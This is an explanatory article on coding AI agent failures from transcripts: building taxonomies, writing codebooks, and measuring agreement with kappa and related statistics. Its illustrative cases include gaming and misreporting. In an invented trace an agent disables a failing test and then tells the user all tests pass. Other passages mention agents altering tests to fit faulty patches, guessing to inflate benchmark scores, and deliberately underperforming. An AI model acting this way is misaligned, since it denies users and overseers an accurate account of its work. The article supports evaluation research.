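# Coding AI failures: how to build a failure taxonomy and test its reliability and validity

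## What it means to code AI failures reliably and validly

Coding AI failures means reading the full record of what an AI system wrote and did on a task and marking which kinds of failure the record contains. The term "coding" comes from the social sciences, where researchers sort newspaper articles, interviews and field notes into categories so that they can count and compare them. Evaluation teams now do the same with records from AI systems, especially agents, which use a language model to plan, call tools and act over many steps. They often report the results as a table of rates, such as the percentage of runs in which each model ignored an instruction. How much readers should trust these rates depends on how reliable and valid the labels are.

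Take an invented case. A user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the way a small program reads dates, and to run the program's twelve tests before reporting back. The agent then does the following:

1. It opens the file that reads dates, finds a faulty line and rewrites it.
2. It runs the twelve tests. Eleven pass, and a test about time zones fails.
3. It runs the twelve tests again, having changed nothing. The same test fails.
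4. It edits the test file so that the time-zone test no longer runs, then runs the rest. Eleven pass.
5. It tells the user that the bug is gone and that all tests pass.

Two careful readers, Ana and Ben, go through this record. Ana marks three failures: the agent repeated a step, skipped a test and falsely reported success. Ben marks only the skipped test. He points out that programmers often rerun a failing test because some tests fail at random. He also notes that every test that ran did pass, and he thinks marking the closing message as a further failure would count one bad decision twice. Neither of them has misread the record. But over a thousand such records, Ana would describe a model that repeats steps and misreports its work, while Ben would describe one that sometimes skips tests.

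The record that Ana and Ben read is a transcript, also called a trace. A code, or label, is a named kind of failure that a reader can mark as present or absent, and a failure taxonomy is a set of codes. The codebook tells readers how to apply them. Menzner and Leidner (2026) write in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a good codebook describes each code clearly and gives examples and counterexamples that distinguish it from the others. A sentence in the codebook about rerunning failed tests would have settled part of Ana and Ben's disagreement. A coder is a person who applies the codebook, and a judge model is a language model that does the same job. Ana applied three codes to one transcript, which is called multi-label coding. In a scheme with fourteen codes, each coder makes fourteen yes-or-no decisions per transcript, because leaving a code unmarked is also a decision.

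### What an accuracy score leaves out

Teams need to code failures because most agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, report only whether the agent passed or failed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error receives the same zero as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project's history. Passes are ambiguous too, since an agent may have understood a bug or may have copied the fix from the project's own records.

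Sometimes the transcripts show that the score is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made it understate the capability of leading agents by nearly 50% on a measure of repeated success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across many benchmarks, reports the opposite error. Its automated reading of transcripts showed that some agents raised their accuracy on AssistantBench, a set of web-search tasks, by guessing from common patterns when they were supposed to search.

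Even a correct score gives little help to someone who wants to repair the system. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, notes that accuracy in mathematics cannot distinguish a model that misreads the problem from one that reasons correctly and then slips. A developer would presumably want to treat those two faults differently.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better outcome benchmarks are not enough, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some dangers don't affect the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same answer as an agent that never considered it. This seems to be a good reason for somebody to read the transcripts, but it doesn't establish that two people who read them will report the same thing.

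### Content analysis measures, grounded theory discovers

Failure coding draws on two older research traditions that had different aims. One of them, content analysis, is concerned with measurement. Krippendorff's 1980 chapter *Validity in Content Analysis* describes it as a body of replicable and valid methods for drawing inferences from communications to their context, and traces its origin to journalists' debates over the quality of the mass media. Klaus Krippendorff wrote his 1967 dissertation on the method, introduced a measure of agreement between coders in the late 1960s, and became a leading authority with his 1980 book *Content Analysis* (Annenberg School for Communication, 2023).

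In this tradition, the analyst writes the coding instructions, and several people apply them separately to the same material. The concern is whether the resulting data describe the material or only the people who read it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) argue in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that the more closely independent observers agree, and the larger the sample on which they agree, the safer it is to assume that another set of observers would have produced the same data.

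Grounded theory starts from material that nobody has categories for yet. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set it out in 1967 in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, which its publisher describes as an aid to generating theory from data. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) had already described its central procedure. The analyst codes each incident into every category that fits, first comparing it with the incidents already there, and stops to write a memo whenever an idea begins to form. For example, nurses' remarks about dying patients ("He was so young") led to a category that Glaser called social loss, and further comparison showed that nurses revised their estimate of the loss as they learned more about the patient.

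Glaser did not design the procedure to guarantee that two analysts working independently would reach the same results. He wanted to allow some vagueness and flexibility because they help people form new ideas. He also held that the same exercise cannot both discover a theory and test it, since the analyst codes only enough material to suggest the theory.

Failure taxonomies for AI tend to need both traditions. A prominent example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they used grounded theory to derive its 14 failure modes from more than 200 traces of seven multi-agent systems. It also reports the share of failures in each of three broad categories: 41.77% were faults in the specification, 36.94% were misalignment between agents, and 21.30% were faults in checking the work. These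 percentages are measurements, and reading traces carefully while inventing the categories does not ensure that another team using them would get similar figures. Establishing that requires a separate test of the kind content analysts developed.

### How labels can be reliable without being valid

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or the same coder at a later date, assign the same codes to the same material. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a short guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff distinguishes three things to check. Stability is whether a coder repeats their own decisions when they code the same documents again. Replicability is whether different coders, working separately from the same instructions, make the same decisions. Accuracy is whether the decisions match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but trusted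 standards rarely exist, so he recommends checking replicability. Failure coding usually lacks a trusted standard too, because there is no authoritative record of why an agent went wrong.

The coders must work alone, using only the same written instructions. If Ana and Ben had discussed the transcript before writing down their labels, they would probably have agreed more, but their agreement would have been weak evidence that the codebook was reliable. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training, discussion among coders and settling doubts by consensus all misleadingly raise agreement.

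Validity is the degree to which a code measures the failure it names and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Establishing validity takes several kinds of evidence, and agreement between coders cannot replace them. Artstein and Poesio note in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Artstein (2012) compares this to a thermometer that gives consistent readings but is not properly calibrated.

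The code "repeats steps" could easily be such a thermometer. Coders given a strict definition might agree on nearly every case, since a repeated command is easy to see in a transcript, but the repetition may not be a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a study that applied the MAST codes to the runs of its own agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, the agents repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Some repetition may be how an agent explores a problem, which was Ben's point about the second test run. Two coders could therefore agree perfectly on this code and still report a "failure rate" that mostly counts ordinary work.

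Beesetty defined a failure called Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. He had a judge model look for it in twelve models' answers to mathematical word problems in eleven languages. In two problems about dogs with spotted puppies, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the words saying that one owner's puppies had spots, so a model that reasoned correctly from the translated text reached 11%, while the answer key gave 89%. In the sample of 32 answers to these faulty versions, the judge model found Compositional Collapse 27 times, while two native-speaking reviewers, working separately, found it 4 and 8 times. The judge model was fairly consistent, but much of what it labeled as Compositional Collapse resulted from a translator's omission.

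The opposite failure occurs when the concept is sound but is applied inconsistently. Most people would accept "falsely reports success" as a real and important failure, but a coder who requires evidence of intent for some transcripts and not for others will produce poor data on it. Apart from the faulty translations, Compositional Collapse also fits this description. On 121 transcripts where both reviewers gave a definite answer, they agreed with each other 83.5% of the time, while each agreed with the judge model only about half the time. People could evidently share the concept. The problem was mostly the judge model's instructions, since much of the gap closed when Beesetty gave the same model the reviewers' wording.

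A sound concept therefore does not guarantee valid labels. Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, because if coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues, however, that some texts are ambiguous and that disagreement about them can be a correct finding about the text. Step 3 of the invented transcript may be an example. But carelessness also produces disagreement, so anyone making this argument has to show that new coders disagree about the same passages.

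### Agreement beyond chance

To say how reliable a code is, a team needs a number. The obvious candidate is the share of transcripts on which two coders agree, but some of that agreement would arise even if neither of them read anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, removes this part:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is how much the two coders agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

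Suppose that Ana and Ben each read 100 transcripts and decide whether the code "repeats steps" applies:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 40 + 40 = 80 of the 100 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if each said "yes" at their usual rate regardless of the transcript. Each says "yes" half the time, so they would both say "yes" in 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of cases and both say "no" in another 0.25, which makes expected agreement 0.50. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, meaning they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

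Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare failures. Artstein and Poesio give an example with two categories, one covering 95% of the items. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

The formula can be applied to Beesetty's data on a real failure code, Compositional Collapse. Of 142 wrong answers, the judge model and the first group of reviewers both found it in 38 and neither found it in 34. The judge model alone found it in 56, and the reviewers alone in 14. Observed agreement is therefore 72 out of 142, or 50.7%. Given how often each found it, the agreement expected by chance is 45.7%, so κ is about 0.09. The same reviewers and judge model agreed much more closely on whether answers were correct, with a κ of 0.93.

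As Menzner and Leidner stress, expected agreement comes from a model of how coders would behave by chance, not from observation, and different coefficients use different models. Kappa in this form handles only two coders and one set of mutually exclusive answers, so a multi-label scheme needs either a separate kappa for each code or a coefficient built for overlapping labels.

Hayes and Krippendorff raise a deeper objection, which is that κ can be higher when coders disagree systematically. A small change to the table shows this. Suppose Ana and Ben still agree on 80 transcripts, 40 of each kind, but in all 20 disagreements Ben says "yes" and Ana says "no". Ana now reports the failure in 40% of transcripts and Ben in 60%. Expected agreement falls to 0.48, and κ rises from 0.60 to about 0.62. By this measure the coders are slightly more reliable, although they now differ by 20 percentage points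 on how often the model fails. Anyone who publishes a κ for a failure code should print the table's four counts beside it.

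## Deriving the categories from transcripts

Ana and Ben could argue about whether a second test run counts as "repeats steps" only because "repeats steps" was already a code. A team without a list of codes can build one by reading failed transcripts and taking notes, as grounded theorists do with interviews.

### From free notes to codes

The team should first choose a varied set of transcripts, covering different tasks, models, agent designs and run lengths. A random sample would mostly repeat the common failures, though it is the right choice for estimating how often a failure happens. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from three different systems: a single agent that serves retail customers, a group of agents that works through troubleshooting guides for cloud services, and another group that does open-ended web and file tasks. This variety helps keep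 the codebook from describing only the quirks of one product.

Then comes open coding. The coder reads each transcript step by step and writes a short free note wherever something goes wrong, with no list of categories to hand. Barke and colleagues recorded the step number, a concrete description that stayed close to the transcript, and the reason it counted as a failure. For the invented transcript about the date bug, the notes might look like this:

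| Step | What happened | Why it may be a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reran all twelve tests with nothing changed | Cost time, though it could show whether the test fails at random |
| 4 | Edited the test file so the failing test no longer runs | The user asked for all twelve tests |
| 5 | Told the user that all tests pass | One test never ran |

Free notes make it harder for readers to find only the failures they expected. They also record details that a checkbox would not, such as the fact that nothing had changed before the second run, which Ana and Ben disagreed about.

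Teams differ on how many failures to record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relays advice from the software writers Gergely Orosz and Hamel Husain to read 100 or more traces, note the first upstream failure in each, and group the notes into five to ten themes. Barke and colleagues marked every failure, including those the agent later recovered from, and then picked out the earliest one from which it never recovered. Noting only the first failure takes less work, but in the invented transcript it would miss the false report in step 5, because other things had already gone wrong. That seems a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether agents report their work honestly.

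The coder compares each new note with the earlier ones, following Glaser's method of constant comparison. Suppose a later transcript shows an agent loosening a test's pass condition until its faulty patch passes. Comparing this with the note on step 4 suggests a wider code, such as "changes the test when the program is at fault". Without these comparisons, the coder tends to give the same failure several names or use one name for failures that have little in common.

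The last step is to group the notes into codes and the codes into broader categories, which grounded theorists call axial coding. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, built a pipeline called AutoTraceGT in which language models do all of this work. After each batch of transcripts, a model compares the new categories with the existing codebook and adds, merges, splits or flags each one. The pipeline logs every decision and links each category to the quoted steps that support it. Human coders would benefit from keeping the same log, because it lets readers trace a category back to its evidence and dispute it.

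### When to stop reading

The usual rule is to stop at saturation, the point where new transcripts no longer produce new codes. This guards against stopping after the first few striking examples, but researchers define saturation differently. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found four approaches to it. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* cites one definition in which new material changes the codebook little or not at all, and another in which every code has appeared once. Lu and colleagues stop when the number of newly added categories stays below a set threshold for two batches in a row. A team that claims saturation should therefore state which rule it used.

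*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how its categories were derived from transcripts. The study covered three tools that try to fix reported bugs in real Python projects, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the tools are agents that decide their own next step, and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence. To start the codebook, two doctoral students with long experience of Python separately read 50 randomly chosen transcripts from only one of the agents, OpenHands, and proposed tentative categories. They then met to merge overlapping categories and clarify the definitions. The process took about 100 person-hours and produced nine categories.

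Four coders, including the original two, then coded 150 failed cases from all three tools, with two coders on each case. They worked on a shared web platform that showed the agent's reasoning, actions and tool feedback round by round. A coder who found a failure the codebook didn't cover could propose a new code, a deletion or a changed definition. The platform notified everyone, any coder could confirm the proposal immediately, and the four reviewed proposals as they came in. A senior researcher settled any disagreement that discussion didn't resolve. The second stage took roughly 620 person-hours and ended with 342 failures in nine categories and 25 subcategories. One subcategory, "validation retreat", covers an agent that alters a test to suit its faulty patch, which is close to what the invented agent did in step 4.

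Liu and colleagues concluded that they had reached saturation because the 150 cases required no categories beyond those in the refined version of the original codebook. This is decent evidence that the nine broad categories cover the common failures of these tools. It is weaker evidence for the 25 subcategories, since coders could revise the codebook throughout and the description of the procedure omits when they last did so.

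A sample can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of failed runs, the chance that a random sample of *n* failed runs contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a sample of 150, the coders would have had about a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of never seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of failed runs.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the problem on a large scale. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates between language models, then drew random samples to see how much of the taxonomy each sample would have turned up:

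| Debates sampled | Share of the finest labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty debates were enough to find every broad category. One of the slowest labels to appear, for agents that misread a tool's output, applied to only 14 debates in the whole collection. The paper counts its labels differently in the main text and the appendix, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact percentages. The curve probably also overstates how many labels a coder would find in a small sample, because it counts a label as found after a single example, and a coder who sees one odd case may not recognize it as an instance of a category.

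Reading more transcripts from the same systems doesn't reveal failures that only other systems have. Agentless, for example, has no stage in which it tests and revises its own patch, so Liu and colleagues could not have found codes for that stage in Agentless traces alone, however many they read. Yet about half of the failed issues for each of the two agents contained a failure at that stage. How often Barke and colleagues' categories were decisive also depended on the kind of task. Missing information from the user was the decisive failure in 33.3% of the failed retail runs and in none of the web and file runs. Safety policies and access restrictions were decisive in 20.5% of the web and file runs and in none of the retail ones.

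A claim of saturation should therefore name the systems whose transcripts were coded. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), which derives a taxonomy from 32 failures of coding agents, states that the taxonomy doesn't transfer directly to other kinds of agent. A team that wants wider coverage can test its finished codes on systems that weren't used to develop them, as Barke and colleagues did with 45 failed runs from other researchers' collections.

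### Borrowed taxonomies and the "other" code

A team can save weeks by adopting a published taxonomy such as MAST, and its results will be easier to compare with other people's. Some teams combine the two approaches. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, derives its failure modes from both the researchers' own transcripts and earlier taxonomies, including MAST.

Borrowed categories may divide the material in the wrong places. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT on transcripts that experts had already sorted with a taxonomy based on the parts of an agent's thinking, such as planning and action. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, AutoTraceGT found agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out. No code in the experts' scheme fitted this failure, because it lies between planning and action. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the experts' code "inefficient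 plan" covered some runs in which the agent alternated between paging through results and starting over, without using anything it had learned. A developer would fix that differently from an ordinary roundabout plan.

"Inefficient plan" was in effect an "other" code. A code openly labeled "other" is more useful if coders must write a free-text note each time they use it. If the notes resemble one another, the scheme is missing a code. Pitre and colleagues automated a similar process. They chose six broad dimensions in advance, left any observation that fitted none of them unassigned, and searched those observations for clusters that might need a new label.

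A nearly empty "other" code is only weak evidence that a taxonomy is complete, because coders who are given a list of labels tend to fit every failure to one of them. As a better check, Pitre and colleagues also had annotators describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates before seeing the taxonomy, and then tried to match the descriptions to its labels. Of the errors described, 93.4% fitted a fine-grained label and 98.1% fitted a broad category.

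Deriving categories from the data can also miss failures. AutoTraceGT recovered 91% of the experts' failure modes on WebShop but only about three quarters on GAIA and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with another language model judging the matches. Some failures are also hard to notice without a theory that predicts them. If an agent deliberately performs below its ability, its transcript may look like ordinary incompetence, and a coder who has never considered the possibility will just write "weak answer". It is probably best to take free notes first and consult published taxonomies afterwards, because a list is hard to forget once read.

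### Criteria drift

Even a coder who starts with a clear list tends to change it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) cites this finding to argue against evaluation tools that make users state all their criteria in advance.

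Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks for a language model's outputs and picks the checks that best match the user's own grades. A model extracted the names of entities from 100 tweets, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had a rule that the extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

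The study is small, and each participant set their own criteria for an unfamiliar task, so it can't show how much a trained coding team would drift. But Shankar and colleagues compare this drift to a familiar problem in grading, where teachers revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong and then have to regrade the first papers.

Drift occurs when a coder's standard changes over time, so the coder labels earlier transcripts by a different standard from later ones. It does the most damage when the coder reads all of one model's transcripts before starting on another's. Suppose two models each make 20 plainly false reports of success in 100 runs, and 15 more that are misleading but literally true. If the coder counts the misleading reports for the first model but decides to exclude them before starting on the second, the published rates will be 35% and 20%, even though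 the models behaved identically. Shuffling the transcripts would spread the error over both models, but each rate would still mix two definitions.

The remedy is to freeze the codebook and recode from the start. Barke and colleagues fixed their definitions once new transcripts stopped producing new kinds of failure, then coded the remaining transcripts and went back over the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues let coders change definitions during the 150 cases and don't mention a second pass, so some early labels may reflect wording that they later dropped. Recoding is tedious but feasible. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per transcript on average, so a second reading of the first 50 would take around 18 hours.

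A team freezes its codebook so that one set of definitions applies to every transcript it compares. It can do this without believing that the criteria are final. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because the participants kept adapting them to whatever the model produced. After the freeze, coders can put failures that fit no category under "other" until the next version.

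People can start to read the same wording differently over weeks, but a team can measure that change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had the same people rate a set of control ideas in two waves, and used the change in those ratings to correct the other ratings. A team could likewise give coders a few transcripts to code a second time.

### Taxonomies made by language models

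Deriving categories by hand takes many hours, so it is natural to give the whole job to language models. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) does this with AdaMAST, a successor to MAST that makes a new taxonomy for each agent system from its own transcripts. AdaMAST fixes only three headings in advance: failures of the system as a whole, failures of a particular role within it, and failures specific to the subject matter.

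A model first reads a sample of transcripts to identify the subject and the agents' roles. It then proposes codes under each heading. Codes for roles come entirely from the transcripts. The other two kinds can start as the model's guesses about what might go wrong, but they are kept only if the transcripts contain evidence for them. Further passes remove duplicates, check that each code is under the right heading and look for gaps. Across 203 recorded runs, the median number of codes in a taxonomy fell from 24 to 20.

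Before anyone uses the taxonomy, a panel of four language models tests it on five held-out transcripts. Each model looks for errors independently, and the panel keeps those that at least two models support. The models then sort the errors under the three headings, assign codes, and discuss the codes for up to two rounds. The taxonomy passes if average agreement between pairs of models reaches a κ of 0.75 on the broad areas and the codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise the system merges, adds or relabels codes and repeats the test, up to five times.

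This test is easier to pass than it sounds. The models compare findings before they assign codes, and they share a growing set of decision rules and examples, so they don't meet Krippendorff's condition that coders work separately. Each round also covers only five transcripts, and a taxonomy that fails can be tested again. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows the codes can be applied consistently, not that they are correct.

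Cemri and colleagues checked correctness against TRAIL, a collection of 117 agent transcripts that four software engineers had labeled using 20 categories. AdaMAST generated its own taxonomy without access to those labels. Four models from three companies then applied the taxonomy, citing evidence for every code and discussing their answers once. A label counted if at least two models gave it. Cemri and colleagues compared the two schemes by grouping both sets of codes into three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system. The models' labels agreed with the engineers' with κ = 0.725 on these areas, but κ fell to about 0.34 on the 20 categories.

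| Who is compared | κ on three broad areas | κ on 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and experts | 0.725 | about 0.34 |
| Each model and experts | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| Pairs of models | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.79 |

Cemri and colleagues point out that AdaMAST's codes were not meant to reproduce TRAIL's categories, and that several codes often correspond to a single TRAIL category. Translating one scheme into the other may therefore explain some of the gap at the fine level. But the models agreed with one another far better than with the experts on the same 20 categories, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Discussion before the final labels would have helped the models agree, and they may also all interpret the transcripts in a way the experts don't.

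In a simpler version of the test, the same panel still matched the experts better with AdaMAST's codes (κ = 0.682) than with the experts' own 20 categories (0.516). However, the 0.682 counts a label if any one of the four models gave it. It drops to 0.500 if two models must agree and to 0.307 if three must.

AdaMAST's taxonomies also differ greatly between subjects. Across six domains, the average overlap between two sets of codes was 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no codes in common) to 1 (identical sets). Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that no fixed checklist would be enough. Part of the difference could be variation between runs, and comparing repeated runs on the same kind of material helps to check this. Lu and colleagues did so for AutoTraceGT, using separate sets of transcripts, and found that codebooks from the same benchmark and model resembled each other significantly more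 than codebooks from different ones.

AutoTraceGT's stopping rule also calls for some caution, because the model that manages the codebook has instructions to merge a new category into an existing one whenever they are compatible. As the codebook grows, more new categories will match an existing one, so additions would tend to fall off even if the transcripts still contained new kinds of failure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule isn't identical to saturation in grounded theory and that models may share blind spots. They recommend treating the resulting categories as hypotheses for people to review. The evidence from TRAIL suggests that the fine-grained codes, which a developer would use to decide what to fix, need that review most.

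## Writing the codebook: units, definitions, and one label or several

Once a team has a list of codes, it must define each one and decide how large a piece of the transcript to label at a time and how many labels each piece may carry. These choices change the published rates even when the coders notice the same failures.

### What goes into a code entry

*Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen*, a reader's notes on a paper by MacQueen and three colleagues, lists six parts of a codebook entry in social research: the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. Exclusions matter because a code's name can mislead. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), which tests language models as coders of political texts, mentions a riot category that doesn't apply if one of the groups involved is a police force, a rule few coders would guess from the word "riot".

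An entry for an AI failure should also state what must be visible in the transcript, so that coders don't have to guess what the agent was thinking. It should name the code that coders are most likely to confuse with it and give a rule for choosing between them. Earlier coding mistakes can help identify that code. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a language model rewrites a tutoring codebook one ambiguous entry at a time, after seeing which categories readers chose instead.

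Here is a complete entry for what the invented agent did in step 5:

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Name | False report of success |
| Definition | The agent tells the user that it completed or checked something, and the transcript shows that it did not. |
| Must be visible | The sentence that makes the claim, and the step (or the absence of a step) that contradicts it. Record both. Evidence of intent is not required. |
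| Counts | "All tests pass", after the agent disabled one of the twelve tests the user asked for. Also count statements that are literally true but would lead the user to believe that a required check had passed. |
| Does not count | "Eleven tests pass, and I disabled the time-zone test." Also exclude predictions, such as "this should fix the bug". |
| Nearest code | Skipped check: the agent omits or disables a check that the user asked for. |
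| Separating rule | "Skipped check" covers what the agent did, and "false report of success" covers what it told the user. If both happened, mark both. |

Under this entry, Ben would have to mark the closing message even though every test that ran passed. He might object that this counts one bad decision twice. A team could reasonably agree with him and write the opposite rule, and the data would be usable as long as every coder followed it.

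Coders need a rule for separating similar failures. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 scientific research tasks, from the first idea to a written report, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Two of the patterns concern an agent's review of its own work. The agent misses a fatal flaw in one, and in the other, called "uncorrected self-awareness", it identifies the flaw but delivers the work unchanged. Coders can tell the two apart by checking whether the agent wrote the flaw down.

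A third pattern, in which agents acknowledge contrary evidence "during analysis" and then ignore it in their conclusions, is harder to place. Fei and colleagues give the example of an agent that compared two ways of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. The agent wrote in its own peer-review section that its main result was uninterpretable because the baseline was almost certainly broken, then opened its abstract with that result. "Uncorrected self-awareness" seems to fit this case at least as well, so two experts who fully understood the transcript could still choose different codes.

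### How the unit changes the counts and the agreement

The unit of coding is the stretch of material that receives labels. It can be a span of a few words, a single step, a whole transcript, or a task, which may include several attempts. Suppose an agent attempts one task three times. It pointlessly repeats a command four times in the first attempt, once in the second, and never in the third. Coding by step gives five failures. Coding by transcript gives a failure in two of the three transcripts (67%), and coding by task gives a failure in the only task (100%).

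Smaller units usually lower agreement, because coders have to agree on where a failure is as well as whether it happened. If Ana marks steps 6 and 9 of a transcript as pointless repetition and Ben marks steps 7 and 9, they agree on the transcript's label but on only one of the three steps that either of them marked. The transcript label hides that they were partly looking at different events, so the larger unit isn't necessarily better. Step labels also help a developer find the fault, and a team can combine them into transcript labels later, but adding step labels to a set of transcript labels would require rereading the transcripts.

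Rules about how many failures to record also affect the counts. Fei and colleagues told a judge model to write up 25 to 40 distinct problems per transcript, though it could list fewer for runs with little to analyze. An automated check normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems, or with fewer than three about the agent's review of its own work, and the judge model then had to resubmit it with at least five more problems. After matching the problems to patterns and counting each pattern once per transcript, they had 12,712 instances in 800 transcripts, or about 16 per transcript. Some of that total is probably due to the quota.

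### Span coding with severity weights in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have used span coding for years, and their experience is useful to anyone planning it for agents. Their main scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, applied it to news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems. Professional translators highlighted each error in the text and gave it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. They then chose a severity independently of the category. Each error added points to the score of its segment, which is a passage of one or more sentences:

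| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a matter of taste | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to code | 25 |

A segment with one major mistranslation, two minor awkward phrases and a minor punctuation error therefore scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, and higher scores are worse. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart, not because they estimated that a major error does five times as much harm to a reader. They left out the "critical" level that many MQM schemes include because they expected the line between critical and major errors to be highly subjective.

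Translators also follow rules for counting errors. Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors, but if the same stretch of text contains several errors, the translator marks only the most severe one. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, which keeps long segments from dominating the score.

The resulting rankings differed sharply from the official ones. For translation from English to German, Freitag and colleagues compared ten sets of translations, three of them made by people. They also had a separate group of professionals give each segment a single overall score from 0 to 6. These are some of the ranks:

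| Translation | Official WMT | Professionals, one score | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 |

From Chinese to English, one human translation rose from ninth place to second, and the system DiDi_NLP fell from second to ninth. Most of this change probably came from using professional translators, with three ratings per segment, rather than from the error labels, because professionals who gave only one overall score produced almost the same order. WMT had used crowd workers for one language pair and a mix of researchers and translators for the other. The labels were more useful for showing what was wrong. From English to German, for example, machine systems lost about four times as many points to mistranslations as human translators did.

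MQM is still widely used. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes it as one of two de facto gold standards at WMT, along with Error Span Annotation (ESA). In ESA, annotators mark error spans and severities but no categories, then give their own score from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) still uses the MQM weights 5, 1 and 0.1. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) notes that the most recent MQM scores no longer stop at 25. A segment with eight major errors scores 25 if annotators may mark only five, and 40 if they may mark them all. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable.

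Almaghout and colleagues also measured how well human annotators agree on MQM labels, using WMT data from 2023 with three independent rounds of annotation. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when two annotators mark exactly the same things and 0 when none of their marks match. It doesn't correct for chance agreement.

| What the annotators had to agree on | F1 |
|---|---|
| Spans that overlap by at least one character | 0.51 |
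| The characters marked | 0.43 |
| An overlapping span, labeled "mistranslation" by both | 0.37 |
| An overlapping span, labeled "awkward" by both | 0.19 |

These annotators were trained and used a mature scheme, so a team that plans to label spans in agent transcripts should expect low agreement at first. Dropping the categories may not raise agreement enough. On ESA data from 2025, which covers more languages, annotators reached only 0.45 on overlapping spans.

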